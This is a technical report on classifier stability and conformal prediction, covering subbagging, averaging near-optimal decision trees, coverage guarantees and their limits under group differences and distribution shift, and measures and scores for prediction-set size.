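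Edelhertz and colleagues measured each example's influence by the average distance that removing it moves the label scores. For several stable classifiers, subbagging made influence more equal across examples but larger overall. The average distance rose from 0.001 to 0.012 for naive Bayes, but fell from 0.156 to 0.010 for the neural network.

Even the neural network's improvement may not be entirely due to influential examples. Both unstable classifiers make random choices during training. Edelhertz and colleagues fixed the seed, but these choices may still change after a removal. Averaging many models also reduces this randomness, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

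### Noise from a finite number of bags

For the stable classifiers, the harm comes mostly from the random choice of bags. Edelhertz and colleagues showed this by running subbagging repeatedly on naive Bayes without removing any training example. The instability was almost the same as with a removal. Each half-size bag leaves out about 3,000 deaths, a far larger change than removing one. A classifier that hardly reacts to a single removal can therefore differ a good deal from bag to bag, and averaging 500 models doesn't completely remove these differences.

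More bags reduce the noise only slowly. The worst-case instability of naive Bayes was 0.980 with 500 bags and 0.985 with 2,500. Such a high figure is less alarming than it looks, because the test compares every retrained ensemble with one original ensemble. If random bags give a death the label "cancer" 2% of the time and "infection" otherwise, the original ensemble will occasionally produce "cancer" by chance, and nearly all the retrained ensembles will then give a different label. A few such cases are likely among 1,726 deaths. More bags should make them rarer, but the worst remaining case can be just as bad.

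The inflated argmax helps because this noise is small and mainly changes answers that were nearly tied. In *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, where the labels are statistical models, choosing the model that won most often across bags likewise improved stability only to a limited extent.

These results are consistent with the theorem about bagging, which limits the instability of the averaged scores but doesn't guarantee an improvement. An earlier result by Elisseeff and colleagues, which Soloff and colleagues discuss, bounds the instability of subbagging by the share of the data in each bag times the original method's instability on a data set the size of one bag. If each bag holds half the data, the bound is half the original method's instability on half the data. If instability is inversely proportional to the amount of data, halving the data doubles it, so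 the bound equals the original method's instability on all the data. In a simulation by Soloff and colleagues with 1,000 examples, logistic regression was already stable, and subbagging with 10,000 bags left it about as stable.

### Averaging near-optimal trees

Edelhertz and colleagues also tried averaging near-optimal models trained on all the data, which avoids weakening each model by withholding half of the examples. They used the method from *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), which lists the small decision trees whose loss is close to the lowest possible. The verbal autopsies have too many variables for this method, so they used credit records and an artificial data set instead.

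The procedure has four steps:

1. List about 5,000 of the best trees.
2. Discard trees that give exactly the same predictions on the test data as another tree.
3. Sort the remaining trees into groups with similar predictions, 50 groups for the credit records and 10 for the artificial data, and take a majority vote within each group.
4. Take a majority vote among the groups.

For the artificial data, Edelhertz and colleagues deleted the training examples near the boundary between the two labels. Many different trees then fit the remaining 204 examples almost equally well, and the test set included many points on which they might disagree. The researchers removed 1,000 of the 7,844 training examples at a time from the credit records and 25 at a time from the artificial data. With the ordinary argmax, the results were:

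| Data and method | Mean instability | Worst instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, one tree | 0.041 | 0.590 | 85.8% |
| Credit, subbagging | 0.005 | 0.555 | 85.7% |
| Credit, near-optimal trees | 0.005 | 0.615 | 85.8% |
| Artificial, one tree | 0.275 | 0.960 | 77.9% |
| Artificial, subbagging | 0.033 | 0.860 | 97.5% |
| Artificial, near-optimal trees | 0.080 | 0.690 | 96.8% |

The near-optimal trees matched subbagging's average on the credit records but not on the artificial data, which Edelhertz and colleagues had designed to suit these trees. On records of criminal defendants, under bootstrap resampling, the trees did somewhat better than subbagging (a mean of 0.052 against 0.067), though their worst case was higher. Edelhertz and colleagues consider the method promising but not yet a general substitute for subbagging, partly because it currently works only for small trees.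 They also chose the number of groups by comparing instability on the same credit and artificial data, so these results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

Averaging near-optimal trees can reduce instability because a change in the data affects only each tree's loss, and therefore which trees make the near-optimal list. Trees that stay on the list vote exactly as before. The method involves no randomness, so the same data always give the same answers. But when a single tree is already very stable, averaging can be less stable than using that tree alone, because other trees may enter or leave the list and change the combined vote.

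The method needs trees that disagree, because a vote among trees with identical predictions gives the same answer as any one of them. Edelhertz and colleagues give the example of two perfectly correlated variables. A tree that uses one and a tree that uses the other are different models, but they always predict the same label. Of the 5,497 trees for the credit records, only 347 gave distinct predictions. Bagging creates disagreement by withholding some of the data from each tree, but near-optimal trees may not disagree.

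More disagreement doesn't reliably bring more stability, though. On the artificial data, under bootstrap resampling, sorting the trees into 500 groups gave an average pairwise disagreement of 0.26 and a mean instability of 0.128. With 10 groups, both were lower, at 0.23 and 0.109. Edelhertz and colleagues suggest that the trees must also depend on different training examples, so that enough trees stay on the list when some data are missing.

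## Conformal prediction: how the coverage guarantee works and what it leaves out

The stable prediction sets for the verbal autopsies often missed the true cause of death. Conformal prediction is instead designed for coverage, which is how often the set contains the true label. It uses any trained classifier to score the true labels of fresh labelled examples, and sets a threshold based on those scores. The prediction set for a new case then includes every label that scores no worse than the threshold.

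### The split algorithm

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration data out of training. It needs a nonconformity score $s(x, y)$, a number that grows as label $y$ fits input $x$ less well according to the trained model. Fermanian, Hebiri and Salmon (2025), in *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation*, name one minus the label's estimated probability as a common choice:

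$$s(x, y) = 1 - \hat p_y(x).$$

Other scores, including adaptive and regularized ones that change the sizes of the sets, fit into the same procedure. With $n$ calibration examples and a miscoverage level of $\alpha$, it has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the training data alone.
2. For each calibration example, compute $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$, the nonconformity score of its true label.
3. Sort these $n$ scores from lowest to highest, and let the threshold $\hat q$ be the one with rank $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
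4. For a new input $x$, report every label whose nonconformity score is at most $\hat q$.

If $k$ is larger than $n$, no score has that rank, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all the labels. For 90% coverage, this happens with fewer than nine calibration examples.

As an invented example, suppose someone calibrates a clothing classifier on 99 pictures with $\alpha = 0.1$. The rank is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the prediction set for a new picture includes every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.38.

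| Picture | Candidate label | Estimated probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ankle boot | Ankle boot | 0.97 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Clear ankle boot | Sneaker | 0.02 | 0.98 | No |
| Doubtful garment | Shirt | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Doubtful garment | T-shirt/top | 0.41 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Doubtful garment | Pullover | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |

The easy picture gets {ankle boot} and the ambiguous one gets {shirt, T-shirt/top}. This is Ha's rule of reporting every label above a fixed probability, except that the calibration data determine the cutoff. A worse classifier would often give the true label a low probability, so the 90th smallest score might be 0.95. Each set would then include every label with a probability of at least 0.05, and the ambiguous picture's set would also include "pullover".

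### Why the sets reach the target

The proof compares the 99 calibration scores with the nonconformity score of the new picture's true label. Nobody can compute this score because the true label is unknown, but the proof uses only its rank.

The classifier was not trained on any of these 100 pictures, so the same fixed function computes each score from one picture and its label. If the pictures are exchangeable, their scores are too. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100.

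The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. In that case at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower. The probability of this is 90/100.

For any $n$ and $\alpha$ with $k \le n$, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in \hat S(X_{n+1})\big) = \frac{\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil}{n+1},$$

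which is at least $1-\alpha$ and less than $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$. With 100 calibration pictures the rank is 91 and coverage is $91/101$, or 90.1%. Someone who instead took the 90th smallest of the 100 scores, because 90% of the calibration pictures fall at or below it, would get only $90/101$, or 89.1%. The $n+1$ in the formula corrects for this.

Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds. For the upper bound, Angelopoulos and colleagues add the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score, which can raise the bound a lot. The crude classifier that gives all ten clothing labels a score of 0.1 has a nonconformity score of 0.9 for every label of every picture. The threshold is also 0.9, so every prediction set contains all ten labels and coverage is 100%.

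The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's accuracy or the shape of the data distribution, but it does assume that the calibration data did not influence the choice of score. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if someone compares two models' errors on the calibration data and then calibrates the better one on the same data.

One can also see the procedure as a series of statistical tests, one for each label. The test for label $y$ asks whether the new picture with that label would look out of place among the calibration examples. Its p-value is

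$$p_y = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge s(x, y)\}}{n+1},$$

and the set contains the labels with $p_y > \alpha$. If 12 of the 99 calibration scores are at least 0.59, "T-shirt/top" has a p-value of 0.13 for the doubtful garment and stays in. If only three are at least 0.93, "pullover" has a p-value of 0.04 and drops out.

### Full conformal prediction

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for training the classifier. With 200 labelled examples, one might have to train on 100 and calibrate on the other 100. Calibrating on the training examples would set the threshold too low, because the model fits them better than new examples.

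Full conformal prediction removes this difference by training on the new example as well. Its label is unknown, so the method tries every candidate label $y$ in turn:

1. Add the new input with label $y$ to the $n$ labelled examples.
2. Train the classifier on all $n+1$ examples.
3. Compute all $n+1$ nonconformity scores with this classifier.
4. Keep $y$ if the new example's score is no higher than the one with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ among them.

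Coverage depends only on the round that uses the true label, so the classifiers trained with wrong labels don't affect the proof, even if they behave oddly. In the true-label round, the new example is one of $n+1$ exchangeable examples, all of which the classifier trained on, so the rank argument applies again. The learning algorithm has to ignore the order of the examples, but it doesn't have to be stable.

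The drawback of full conformal prediction is that it takes much more computation. For the clothing pictures, it requires training ten classifiers for every new picture, or 100,000 for the test set, while the split version trains one. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) develops the full version for images and gives as one motive that methods that use data inefficiently are more prone to fall below the target in a particular deployment. The theorem allows such shortfalls because its 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples.

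### How a 90% method can fail a group

The guarantee is marginal, so high coverage for one group can offset low coverage for another. Suppose 80% of a shop's pictures come from a studio and 20% from customers' phones. The true label's nonconformity score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5 for studio pictures, and between 0 and 1 for phone pictures, which are harder to classify.

With plenty of calibration data, the threshold for 90% coverage comes out at 0.5. All of the studio pictures' true labels score below that, but only half of the phone pictures' do:

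$$0.8 \times 100\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 90\%.$$

The coverage guarantee holds, but when a customer sends in a phone picture, the prediction set misses the true label half of the time.

Calibrating each group separately fixes this. The threshold becomes 0.45 for studio pictures and 0.90 for phone pictures, and both groups have 90% coverage. A studio picture's set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.55, while a phone picture's set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.10. The phone sets will usually be larger because the classifier is less reliable on those pictures. This method requires knowing each new picture's group, and the groups must not depend on the calibration data.

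Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found uneven coverage in photographs of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. With 500 calibration images, overall coverage was close to the target, but the sets covered ordinary moles more often than the target and all six other diagnoses less often. A clinic would want higher coverage for the dangerous diagnosis, melanoma, than for moles. They also warn that a method with 90% coverage could cover 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients if black patients made up only 5% of the data.

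The same problem appears when inputs are grouped by how reliable the classifier is on them. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a test on small photographs, 10% of which came from a deliberately corrupted version of the data set. An input's reliability was the classifier's accuracy on the 50 most similar examples. Standard conformal sets had 90% coverage overall but less on the unreliable inputs, where users most need a warning.

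### A separate threshold for each label

Class-conditional coverage is the requirement that the sets contain the true label at the target rate for each label separately:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in \hat S(X_{n+1}) \mid Y_{n+1} = y\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Coverage of at least 90% within every group or label implies marginal coverage of at least 90%, because marginal coverage is a weighted average of those coverages. When calibrating by label, the new input's label is unknown, unlike its group, so each candidate label's score is compared with the scores of calibration examples that have that label. If $n_y$ calibration examples have label $y$, the threshold for $y$ is the score with rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n_y+1) \rceil$ among their scores.

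Suppose shirts are hard to recognise and have a threshold of 0.85, while T-shirts have a threshold of 0.55. The doubtful garment's score for "shirt" is 0.54, well below 0.85, so its set includes that label. Its score for "T-shirt/top" is 0.59, above 0.55, so the set now excludes that label. Separate thresholds can therefore make some sets smaller and others larger.

Each label needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration examples, which means nine for 90% coverage and 99 for 99% coverage. A label with fewer has an infinite threshold and appears in every set. In a random sample of 99 clothing pictures, about three of the ten labels would typically have fewer than nine examples. With 10,000 calibration pictures, each label would have about 1,000, well above both minimums.

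Real data sets are often much less balanced. Fermanian and colleagues study Pl@ntNet, a service that identifies plants from users' photographs, and consider it infeasible to collect enough examples of the many rare species. They instead improve the prediction sets by combining the p-values from several photographs of the same plant. In 2023 Ding and colleagues proposed pooling labels into clusters, so that each threshold is calculated from more data. A shared threshold no longer guarantees the target coverage for every label in the cluster.

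Mehrtens and colleagues also object that calibrating for every combination of diagnosis, sex and skin colour takes a great deal of labelled data, which may be better used to improve the classifier. This is a fair point when a few hundred more examples would make the classifier much more accurate. But a more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee coverage for melanoma, and measuring that coverage still requires keeping enough melanoma images out of training.

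### Why no useful method guarantees coverage for every input

Even with a separate threshold for each diagnosis, the guarantee holds only on average over many patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25. A patient would prefer the target to hold for people with exactly their characteristics. This property is called input-conditional coverage, and it requires coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ conditional on (almost) every input $x$.

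Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this under three premises:

- The guarantee holds for every possible distribution of the data.
- The method learns from a finite number $n$ of independent examples.
- No single input has a positive probability, as with exact continuous measurements, so the same input practically never occurs twice.

Under these premises, the method has to include every label, however absurd, in the set for any given input with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Adding up these probabilities over the $L$ labels gives the average set size:

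$$\mathbb{E}|\hat S(x)| = \sum_{y=1}^{L} \mathbb{P}\big(y \in \hat S(x)\big) \ge (1-\alpha)L.$$

For 90% coverage with ten labels, the sets must contain at least nine labels on average. A method that ignores the data can achieve the same coverage and average size by reporting all ten labels 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. It can be illustrated with a clear picture of an ankle boot and the absurd label "dress". In a hypothetical second world, each example has a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of being this exact picture labeled "dress", and is otherwise drawn as in the real world. The exact picture has probability zero of being drawn from the real world, so in the second world its label is practically always "dress". The guarantee covers every distribution, including this one, so in the second world the method must include "dress"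 in the picture's set with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

But the two worlds produce nearly the same data. A data set of $n$ examples from the second world contains a planted picture with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, and otherwise looks just like data from the real world. In the real world, the method must therefore include "dress" with probability at least $1 - \alpha - n\varepsilon$. With 60,000 examples and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, the last term is 0.00006. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the probability is at least $1-\alpha$.

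Digital pictures technically violate the third premise, because 784 pixels with 256 shades of grey allow only a finite number of pictures. But the argument works almost unchanged if every picture has a probability far below $1/n$. One could in principle calibrate each distinct picture separately, as with groups, but a new picture would have no calibration examples, so its set would contain all ten labels.

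The theorem implies that a method with this guarantee gives uninformative sets even when the data are simple and well behaved, because it must allow for the planted pictures. It doesn't show that a particular classifier's coverage is uneven. If similar inputs have similar label probabilities, some methods approach input-conditional coverage as the amount of data grows. However, this relies on an extra assumption about the data, and conformal prediction was appealing because it needed so few assumptions.

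Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. It requires at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. An ordinary conformal method achieves this if its target is raised to 99.5%. It then misses at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if all of these fall in one group with a tenth of the population, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. But the prediction sets become much larger for everyone. Barber and colleagues proved, for numerical outcomes, that essentially no method can do better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of that size. Guaranteeing coverage for a limited collection of groups, such as patients who resemble one another, is more manageable, but it gets harder as the collection grows richer.

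### When new data differ from the calibration data

The rank argument also fails if new examples come from a different distribution than the calibration examples. Suppose phone pictures rise from 20% to 60% of the shop's pictures. With the single threshold of 0.5, the sets still cover all studio pictures and half of the phone pictures, but overall coverage falls from 90% to 70%. Likewise, for the verbal autopsies, a conformal threshold based on the training deaths would have had no coverage guarantee in Dar es Salaam, where the test deaths occurred.

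In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) measured such losses on supply-chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. For each of eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms, Lee trained classifiers on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the data from February to July, and tested them on later data. The target coverage was 90%, and the figures are averages over 50 training runs.

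| Label to predict | Importance of the top feature | Fall in coverage, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, single items | 28.9% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 23.9% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, whole orders | 23.7% | 8.5 |

The pandemic affected all eight tasks at the same time, but the loss of coverage ranged from almost none to nearly all. In the worst case, the sets contained the true label only about 12% of the time. The classifiers that failed badly each relied mostly on one feature. These features included transaction numbers, which hardly ever recur in later data. Classifiers that relied on products or organisations lost less coverage.

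The importance of the top feature is only a rough warning sign that coverage will fall. It was nearly as high for the sales office, where coverage hardly changed, as for the sales group, where coverage collapsed. It also correlated much less strongly with the loss of coverage for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the table.

Standard statistical tests for a change in the data were even less useful for predicting the loss of coverage. They detected a change in all eight tasks, but their results hardly correlated with the size of the loss. This is consistent with a bound that Lee cites, which limits the loss to the total variation distance between the distributions of nonconformity scores in the calibration data and in the new data. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.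 Inputs can therefore change a great deal without much loss of coverage, as long as the true labels' scores stay much the same.

Wrong labels in the calibration data are a different kind of mismatch, and they often make the sets too large rather than too small. Sesia proved that coverage of the true labels stays at or above the target if the labelling errors do not depend on the input beyond its true label, and if the classifier tends to score the true label above the others. Random mistakes then raise the calibration scores, which raises the threshold.

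### Repairing the guarantee

The most direct way to check coverage in a new setting is to use labelled examples from it. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, a 2026 evaluation of models for chronic kidney disease, reports that coverage fell from 97% to 22%, against a target of 90%, when the data changed to a database of hospital records. The paper therefore recommends tracking coverage as a signal that a model is outside its valid domain. The drop was not apparent from the prediction sets themselves. One of the models gave a single label for practically every patient, and that label was wrong about three quarters of the time.

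The same labelled examples can supply a new threshold. Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and coverage fell below the target at two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. Recalibration doesn't change the classifier, so if the classifier does worse in the new setting, the sets will be larger. Each new setting also needs its own labelled images. In Lee's data, retraining the classifiers recovered about 19 percentage points of coverage on average, but this result came from a single run and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

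If only the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the old calibration examples is enough. In the shop, phone pictures are now three times as common as in the calibration data, and studio pictures are half as common. Each phone picture therefore gets a weight of 3 and each studio picture a weight of 0.5. The new threshold is the score at which 90% of the total weight has accumulated (the new picture's own weight also counts towards the total). With plenty of data, it moves from 0.5 to 0.83 and restores the average:

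$$0.4 \times 100\% + 0.6 \times 83.3\% = 90\%.$$

Coverage for phone pictures is still below 90%, because weighting restores only the marginal guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds if the weights are the true ratios of the new frequencies to the old ones. In practice these ratios are unknown, but unlabelled inputs from the new setting are enough to estimate them if the probability of each label for a given input has stayed the same.

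A change in the mix of labels calls for weights that depend on the label. For example, a disease may be more common in one region than another but look the same in both. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest using past patient records to estimate the new frequencies. Class-conditional calibration doesn't need these frequencies. If the sets include each label at least 90% of the time when it is the correct one, and the inputs with each label look as they did before, coverage is at least 90% for any mix.

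When the inputs look different and the new ones are unlabelled, the remaining options are weaker. One is pseudo-calibration, which uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for the new inputs. The predicted label always has the lowest nonconformity score, so the threshold tends to come out too low. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, compensate by replacing some predictions with random labels where the classifier is unsure. On three datasets of small images, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The coverage they can prove depends on the classifier's original error and on how far the inputs have shifted.

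In some applications the true labels arrive soon after the predictions. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses these labels to keep adjusting the threshold, making the sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. It aims for the target coverage on average over time, even if the data keep changing. In Lee's experiments it restored overall coverage after severe shifts, but the sets became much less informative.

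## Set size, single-label sets and the usefulness of a prediction set

Any method can reach its coverage target by making its sets larger, so sets that meet the target may still not be very useful. Researchers usually judge usefulness by average set size, but two methods with the same average can be very different to use.

### What the average size hides

Suppose that 80 of 100 clothing pictures are easy and 20 are hard. Method A reports the two highest-scoring labels for every picture. Method B reports one label for each easy picture and six for each hard one. With invented but consistent numbers, they might compare like this:

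| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Average set size | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of singletons | 0% | 80% |
| Share of correct singletons | 0% | 74% |
| Set size, easy and hard pictures | 2 and 2 | 1 and 6 |
| Coverage, easy and hard pictures | 97.5% and 60% | 92.5% and 80% |

A shop that sends every picture whose prediction set has more than one label to an employee would send all 100 under method A and 20 under method B. Unlike method A's, method B's set sizes also show which pictures are hard. But an app with room for only two suggestions could not display a set of six, so its designer might prefer method A.

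The share of singletons is easy to inflate. If one picture in ten shows a shirt, a classifier that outputs only "shirt" for every picture has 100% singletons, but 90% of them are wrong. The share of correct singletons doesn't have this problem, because it can't exceed the accuracy of the argmax when each singleton contains the highest-scoring label.

Some measures combine correctness and size in one number. Let $d$ be $1/|\hat S(x)|$ if the set contains the true label and 0 if it doesn't. This is the discounted accuracy, and it equals the chance of being right for someone who picks a label from the set at random. Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá proposed two utilities in 2012 that give sets more credit than that:

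$$u_{65} = 1.6\,d - 0.6\,d^2, \qquad u_{80} = 2.2\,d - 1.2\,d^2.$$

For a set of two labels that includes the right one, $d = 0.5$, so $u_{65} = 0.8 - 0.15 = 0.65$ and $u_{80} = 1.1 - 0.3 = 0.80$, which is where the names come from. A correct single-label set scores 1 on both measures, and a set of three that includes the right label scores 0.47 and 0.60. The credit above 0.5 for a pair rewards admitting doubt instead of guessing, and its size depends on how much the user dislikes risk.

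In the example, method A scores 0.585 on $u_{65}$ and method B scores 0.78. On $u_{80}$ their scores are closer, at 0.72 and 0.79. The choice of utility also determines when a second label is worth adding. If the classifier's scores are the true probabilities, a pair has a higher expected $u_{65}$ than the top label alone when the second label is more than 54% as likely as the first. For $u_{80}$, the threshold is 25%. This is why Soloff and colleagues' inflated argmax, which adds labels only for near-ties, did worse than most of its rivals on $u_{80}$, which gives more credit to pairs.

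### Three nonconformity scores on the same picture

Conformal prediction guarantees the same coverage with any nonconformity score, so the choice of score mainly affects which inputs get large sets and how large they are. The least-ambiguous score of Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman is one minus the label's estimated probability, the score used in the worked examples so far. Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced adaptive prediction sets (APS) in 2020. APS scores a label by adding up the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it, plus a random fraction $u$ of its own. The regularized version (RAPS) adds a penalty for low-ranked labels. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, give its formula, which in this report's notation is

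$$s(x, y) = \sum_{\ell:\, \hat p_\ell(x) > \hat p_y(x)} \hat p_\ell(x) \;+\; u\,\hat p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\,\max(0,\ r_y - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

Here $r_y$ is the label's rank, $k_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of labels that receive no penalty, and $u$ is a random draw between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives APS.

This example returns to the doubtful garment, with $u = 0.5$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k_{\text{reg}} = 2$. The labels ranked above pullover, for example, have a total probability of 0.87. Adding half of pullover's own probability of 0.07 gives an APS score of 0.905, and RAPS adds a penalty of 0.1 because pullover ranks third. Each score has its own threshold, which normally comes from the calibration data, but the thresholds below are invented.

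| Label | Estimated probability | Least-ambiguous | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| T-shirt/top | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Pullover | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.905 | 1.005 |
| Coat | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.960 | 1.160 |
| Dress | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.990 | 1.290 |
| Threshold | | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The least-ambiguous score and RAPS give {shirt, T-shirt/top}, and APS adds the pullover. The differences are larger for a blurred picture with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With the same thresholds and the same draw, APS gives four labels and RAPS gives three. The least-ambiguous score gives an empty set, because even the top label's score of 0.70 is above the threshold.

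If the estimated probabilities are correct, the least-ambiguous score gives the smallest average set size for its coverage. It applies one probability cutoff to all inputs, so every label it includes is more likely to be right than any label it leaves out. The drawback is that hard inputs may get an empty set because none of their labels reaches the cutoff.

APS is designed for even coverage instead. With correct probabilities, the true label's APS score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every input, so a threshold of 0.9 gives 90% coverage for easy and hard inputs alike. But a classifier with 1,000 labels may give hundreds of them tiny probabilities that are mostly noise, and APS has to add these labels to the set until the total probability reaches the threshold. RAPS adds a penalty that keeps such labels out, but this also limits how much sets can grow on hard inputs. With a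 very large penalty, RAPS behaves much like a top-$k$ rule.

Angelopoulos, Bates, Jordan and Malik introduced RAPS in 2020 and reported that its sets on ImageNet were often five to ten times smaller than those from a simple cumulative cutoff on rescaled scores. RAPS became a standard choice, although in more recent comparisons the older least-ambiguous score produced smaller sets on average.

### Why some sets are empty

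Empty sets look like a mistake, but a sufficiently accurate classifier makes them unavoidable. Suppose the top label is right for 95% of inputs and the target coverage is 90%. If every set included the top label, coverage would be at least 95%. Without ties, however, split conformal prediction brings coverage down to almost exactly 90%, so some sets must leave out the top label. All three scores add labels in order of probability, and a set without the top label is therefore empty. In general,

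$$\mathbb{P}(\text{empty set}) \ge \text{accuracy} - \text{coverage},$$

which is at least 5% here. Soloff and colleagues' averaged clothing networks were right 89.3% of the time, so a target of 80% would leave at least about 9% of the pictures without a label.

The score determines which inputs get empty sets. The least-ambiguous score gives them to the most ambiguous inputs, such as the blurred picture. This can happen even if accuracy is below the target. An empty set then works as a warning, although set size no longer grows steadily with difficulty. With APS, empty sets often fall on easy inputs. The clear ankle boot, with a probability of 0.97, has an APS score of $0.97u$. This is above the threshold of 0.92 for about 5% of random draws, and the resulting empty sets give no information about the picture.

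Empty sets also distort the measures. They lower the average size, possibly below one, so a method may look more informative because it sometimes returns no labels. The disjointness measure of stability counts an empty set as contradicting every other set, including another empty one.

The usual remedy for an empty set is to report the top label instead. This can only raise coverage, and it keeps coverage from falling below the classifier's accuracy. If a person makes the final choice, the system can instead offer all the labels, as in the experiment in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023).

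### Scores designed for single labels

If a second label means that an employee has to step in, the step from one label to two costs more than the step from five to six. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, built a score around this difference. They start from the goal of minimising

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat S(X)| > 1\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}|\hat S(X)|$$

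at a given coverage. Each label costs $\lambda$, and the second label costs an extra 1 because it ends the singleton. Against this, a set earns a reward of $\eta$ per unit of probability it includes. A label's nonconformity score is the lowest $\eta$ at which the best set for that input includes it.

With $\lambda = 0.5$, adding "T-shirt/top" to the doubtful garment's set raises the penalty by 1.5 and the set's probability by 0.41, so the label's score is $1.5/0.41 \approx 3.7$. For the blurred picture, adding only the second label would require a reward of $1.5/0.25 = 6$. The third and fourth labels add only 0.5 each to the penalty, so adding all three labels together raises the penalty by 2.5 and the probability by 0.60, which requires a reward of about 4.2. The three labels therefore share one score, and the set jumps from one label to four.

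Wang and colleagues tested the score on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 network, on microscope images of kidney cells with eight possible labels, and on multiple-choice questions answered by a small language model. The target coverage was 95%. The percentages are the share of sets with more than one label.

| Method | ImageNet: size | ImageNet: over one label | Kidney cells: size | Kidney cells: over one label | Questions: size | Questions: over one label |
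|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cutoff at 0.95 | 44.96 | 46.0% | 3.29 | 86.6% | 2.65 | 74.5% |
| RAPS | 3.16 | 60.3% | 2.84 | 84.4% | 2.60 | 77.9% |
| Least-ambiguous | 2.27 | 46.6% | 2.65 | 78.8% | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| Singleton-optimized | 2.48 | 37.0% | 2.85 | 63.8% | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| Same, with $\lambda = 0$ | 249.45 | 24.9% | 4.93 | 56.2% | 2.63 | 54.4% |

Compared with the least-ambiguous score, the new score adds about a fifth of a label to the average set on ImageNet, and roughly one picture in ten no longer gets a set of several labels. If only singletons count, as in the bottom row, the method reports either the top label alone or all 1,000 labels, which meets the coverage target but is useless for a quarter of the pictures. Wang and colleagues use separate data to choose $\lambda$ at the point where further gains in singletons start to require a much larger increase in average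 set size. They also extend the method to other size limits, for example when two employees can each check one label and only sets of three or more are a problem.

The objective treats an empty set as no worse than a singleton, so it favors sets with at most one label, a slightly weaker requirement than exactly one. The quality of the classifier matters more than the choice between the two best scores. With a vision transformer, a stronger network, the least-ambiguous score gave more than one label to only 22.4% of the ImageNet pictures, and the singleton-optimized score to 17.5%.

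### Training a classifier to give small sets

All of these scores are applied to a classifier that has already been trained. Conformal training changes the classifier by adding a penalty for large prediction sets to the usual training loss. Set size changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. ConfTr, from 2022, therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision about including a label with a value that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and computes a smoothed threshold for each batch of training examples. Calibrating the trained classifier in the ordinary way on fresh data preserves the coverage guarantee.

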